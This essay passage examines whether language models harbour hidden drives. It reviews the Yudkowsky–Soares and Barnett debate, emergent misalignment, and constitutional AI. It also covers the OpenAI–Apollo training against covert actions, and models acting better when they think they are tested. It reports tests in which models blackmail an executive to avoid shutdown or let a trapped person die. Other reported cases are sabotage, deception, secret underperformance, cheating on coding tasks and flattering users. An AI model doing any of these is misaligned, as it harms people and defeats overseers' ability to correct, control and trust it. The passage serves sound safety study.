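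The actress shows that imitating a state doesn't require being in it. But we know she has motives of her own away from the bar, and the two sides dispute whether anything in a language model corresponds to these. Yudkowsky and Soares put the issue more carefully in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, where they ask what mechanisms produce a chatbot's nice behaviour and what those mechanisms would lead it to pursue if it became superintelligent. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that a model that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour.

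Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look for evidence in unusual situations. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists cases in which models blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users, fed delusions or praised Hitler. They argue that we should expect such cases if AIs have strange drives that match helpfulness only under ordinary conditions.

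In November 2025, Barnett and his two co-founders at the AI company Mechanize answered the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They object that nothing on the list is alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that the behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use these systems every day without catching them plotting to kill everyone. A commenter replied that motives don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a person who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster. That seems right. The objection weakens the book's account of why models misbehave much more than its claim that they might.

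Barnett and colleagues also compare suspicion of friendly models to suspecting, without specific evidence, that a colleague's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. Invented numbers can illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a robustly helpful model and one with strange drives would both behave well in 99.9% of ordinary conversations. Then we could not learn which one we have from ordinary conversations, however many we observed. Suppose also that in a rare and stressful situation, the helpful model misbehaves 1% of the time and the strange one 50%. One failure there multiplies the odds that the model is strange by 50. A person who began at even odds should now be 98% sure that it is strange, but one who began at 1,000 to 1 against should still think it 20 to 1 against.

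Both sides argue about evolution because a great deal depends on how likely strange drives were to begin with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favored people who had children but produced people who use contraceptives. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison fails because selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. A language model also already has a concept of helpfulness when its developers start training it to be helpful, whereas no animal had a concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive.

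These are good reasons to think that developers have more control than evolution had. They don't show how much more, and upbringing is not a very precise method either.

Other critics accept more of the book's argument. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI can follow instructions safely with more error in its motives than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) argues that the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI is significant but not close to certain, partly because designers might be able to make the AI humble, cautious and multilateral. Both replies lower the standard that a description of values has to meet, much as Barnett did by discussing limited tasks.

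### Bad code and bad character

An experiment from early 2025 bears on how moral concepts affect what models do. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it a handful of open questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

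They also ran controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The last control is the most informative, since it suggests that the model changed because of what the insecure code implied about someone who would slip it to an unsuspecting user, rather than because of the code itself.

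Later studies have offered different explanations. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that seemed to correspond to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the models behave worse, and training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that narrow training erodes the alignment that developers had put in earlier. If so, the erosion must be selective, because the educational examples didn't cause it.

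Emergent misalignment is evidence against the claim of Barnett and colleagues that "you do get what you train for", because nobody had trained the model to say that people should be enslaved. But the model generalised in a recognisably human way, since we would also think worse of a programmer who secretly sabotaged a customer's software. The result also suggests that the model represents its own conduct as "good" or "bad", so that a small change in one area changes its behaviour in many others.

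Yudkowsky and Soares write in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that this result makes them slightly more optimistic. If bad behaviours go together, good ones might too, and fairly weak AIs could be more useful than they had expected. They doubt the result helps with superintelligence, because a model's idea of goodness may differ from actual goodness, perhaps by giving too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. A model can also have a concept of goodness without that concept controlling the whole system.

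Their objection about control is the stronger one here because the experiment supports it. If 6,000 examples can switch a model from professing good values to professing bad ones, its good behaviour wasn't very robust. But someone had to retrain the model to produce the change, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model would turn bad by itself.

### Knowing that an act is wrong and doing it

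In June 2025, Anthropic published tests that placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model managing the company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. When the shutdown also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but still sent the threat. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

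In a more extreme scenario, an executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. If Anyone Builds It reports that nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to let him die to avoid an update.

These tests show that a model can state that an act is wrong and still choose it, even when it has room to reason first. They separate moral knowledge from action more clearly than the emergency-room example, where the model could answer only with a single letter. The tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenarios to leave the model few alternatives. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real deployments. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

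The motive behind the threats, if any, is also unclear. The model may have given great weight to its assigned goal or its own survival, or it may have continued a story in which an affair and a deadline made blackmail the obvious next step. Anthropic tried to check this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of runs in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was merely playing along with obvious fiction. But the model's written opinion about its situation is itself an output, and may not have caused the threat.

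A less dramatic version of the same gap has appeared in ordinary use. If Anyone Builds It describes long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of people who were losing touch with reality. When asked in the abstract, ChatGPT says that encouraging delusions is harmful and wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know why it does so anyway. It may be pursuing something other than the user's welfare, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. Or, after six hours of conversation, it may in some sense have lost access to the knowledge it shows when asked directly. A reminder might fix the second problem, which is a fault of attention, but it wouldn't help for long with the first.

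Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that the gap is fundamental. He says that chatbots don't base their conversational behaviour on what they know, and that more data and training won't change this because of how developers train language models. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that this claim is too strong, since two versions of the same base model differed in whether they acted on their own judgements. Emergent misalignment also suggests this, because a change in what the model had learned about character spread through its behaviour. The connection between knowledge and behaviour seems to exist but to be unreliable.

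### Training on written principles

If that connection depends on training, developers might be able to strengthen it. Anthropic has tried to do this with written principles since 2022. In its original method, constitutional AI, a language model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle, rewrites it and trains on the improved version. A model also compares pairs of answers using the principles, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. Human raters judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on people's labels of harm.

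This is close to what Barnett had in mind. A short list of English sentences, together with a model that understood them, replaced many thousands of human judgements. That is good evidence that specifying ordinary decent behaviour now takes little human effort. But the raters judged answers to prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the system would behave with more power or less supervision.

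In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which gives reasons for its principles instead of only listing them. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight. A constitution can therefore express at least a rough version of the corrigibility Yudkowsky wanted to instil, but the text can't show whether Claude has acquired it.

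Tests on earlier models show more about what further training can do. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 readily took part in sabotage and deception when its instructions encouraged that kind of reasoning. If Anyone Builds It quotes Anthropic's account of the final version, in which extreme actions such as blackmail were rare and difficult to elicit, but still more common than in earlier models. Anthropic tested the final version with similar scenarios of its own rather than repeating Apollo's tests, and its later blackmail test showed that blackmail could still be elicited.

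The clearest numbers come from an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo published in September 2025. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and reason about written rules against deceiving the people they work for, then tested the models for covert actions, such as lying or secretly underperforming, in situations unlike those used in training.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
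|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell by a factor of about 30. The test situations were new, so the models had not simply memorised which acts to avoid. Kovarik asked for this kind of generalisation, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that knowing a principle can't affect what a model does.

After the training, however, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief by itself made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested. To measure how much, researchers need tests that the models can't distinguish from real use, and these become harder to build as models get better at recognizing tests.
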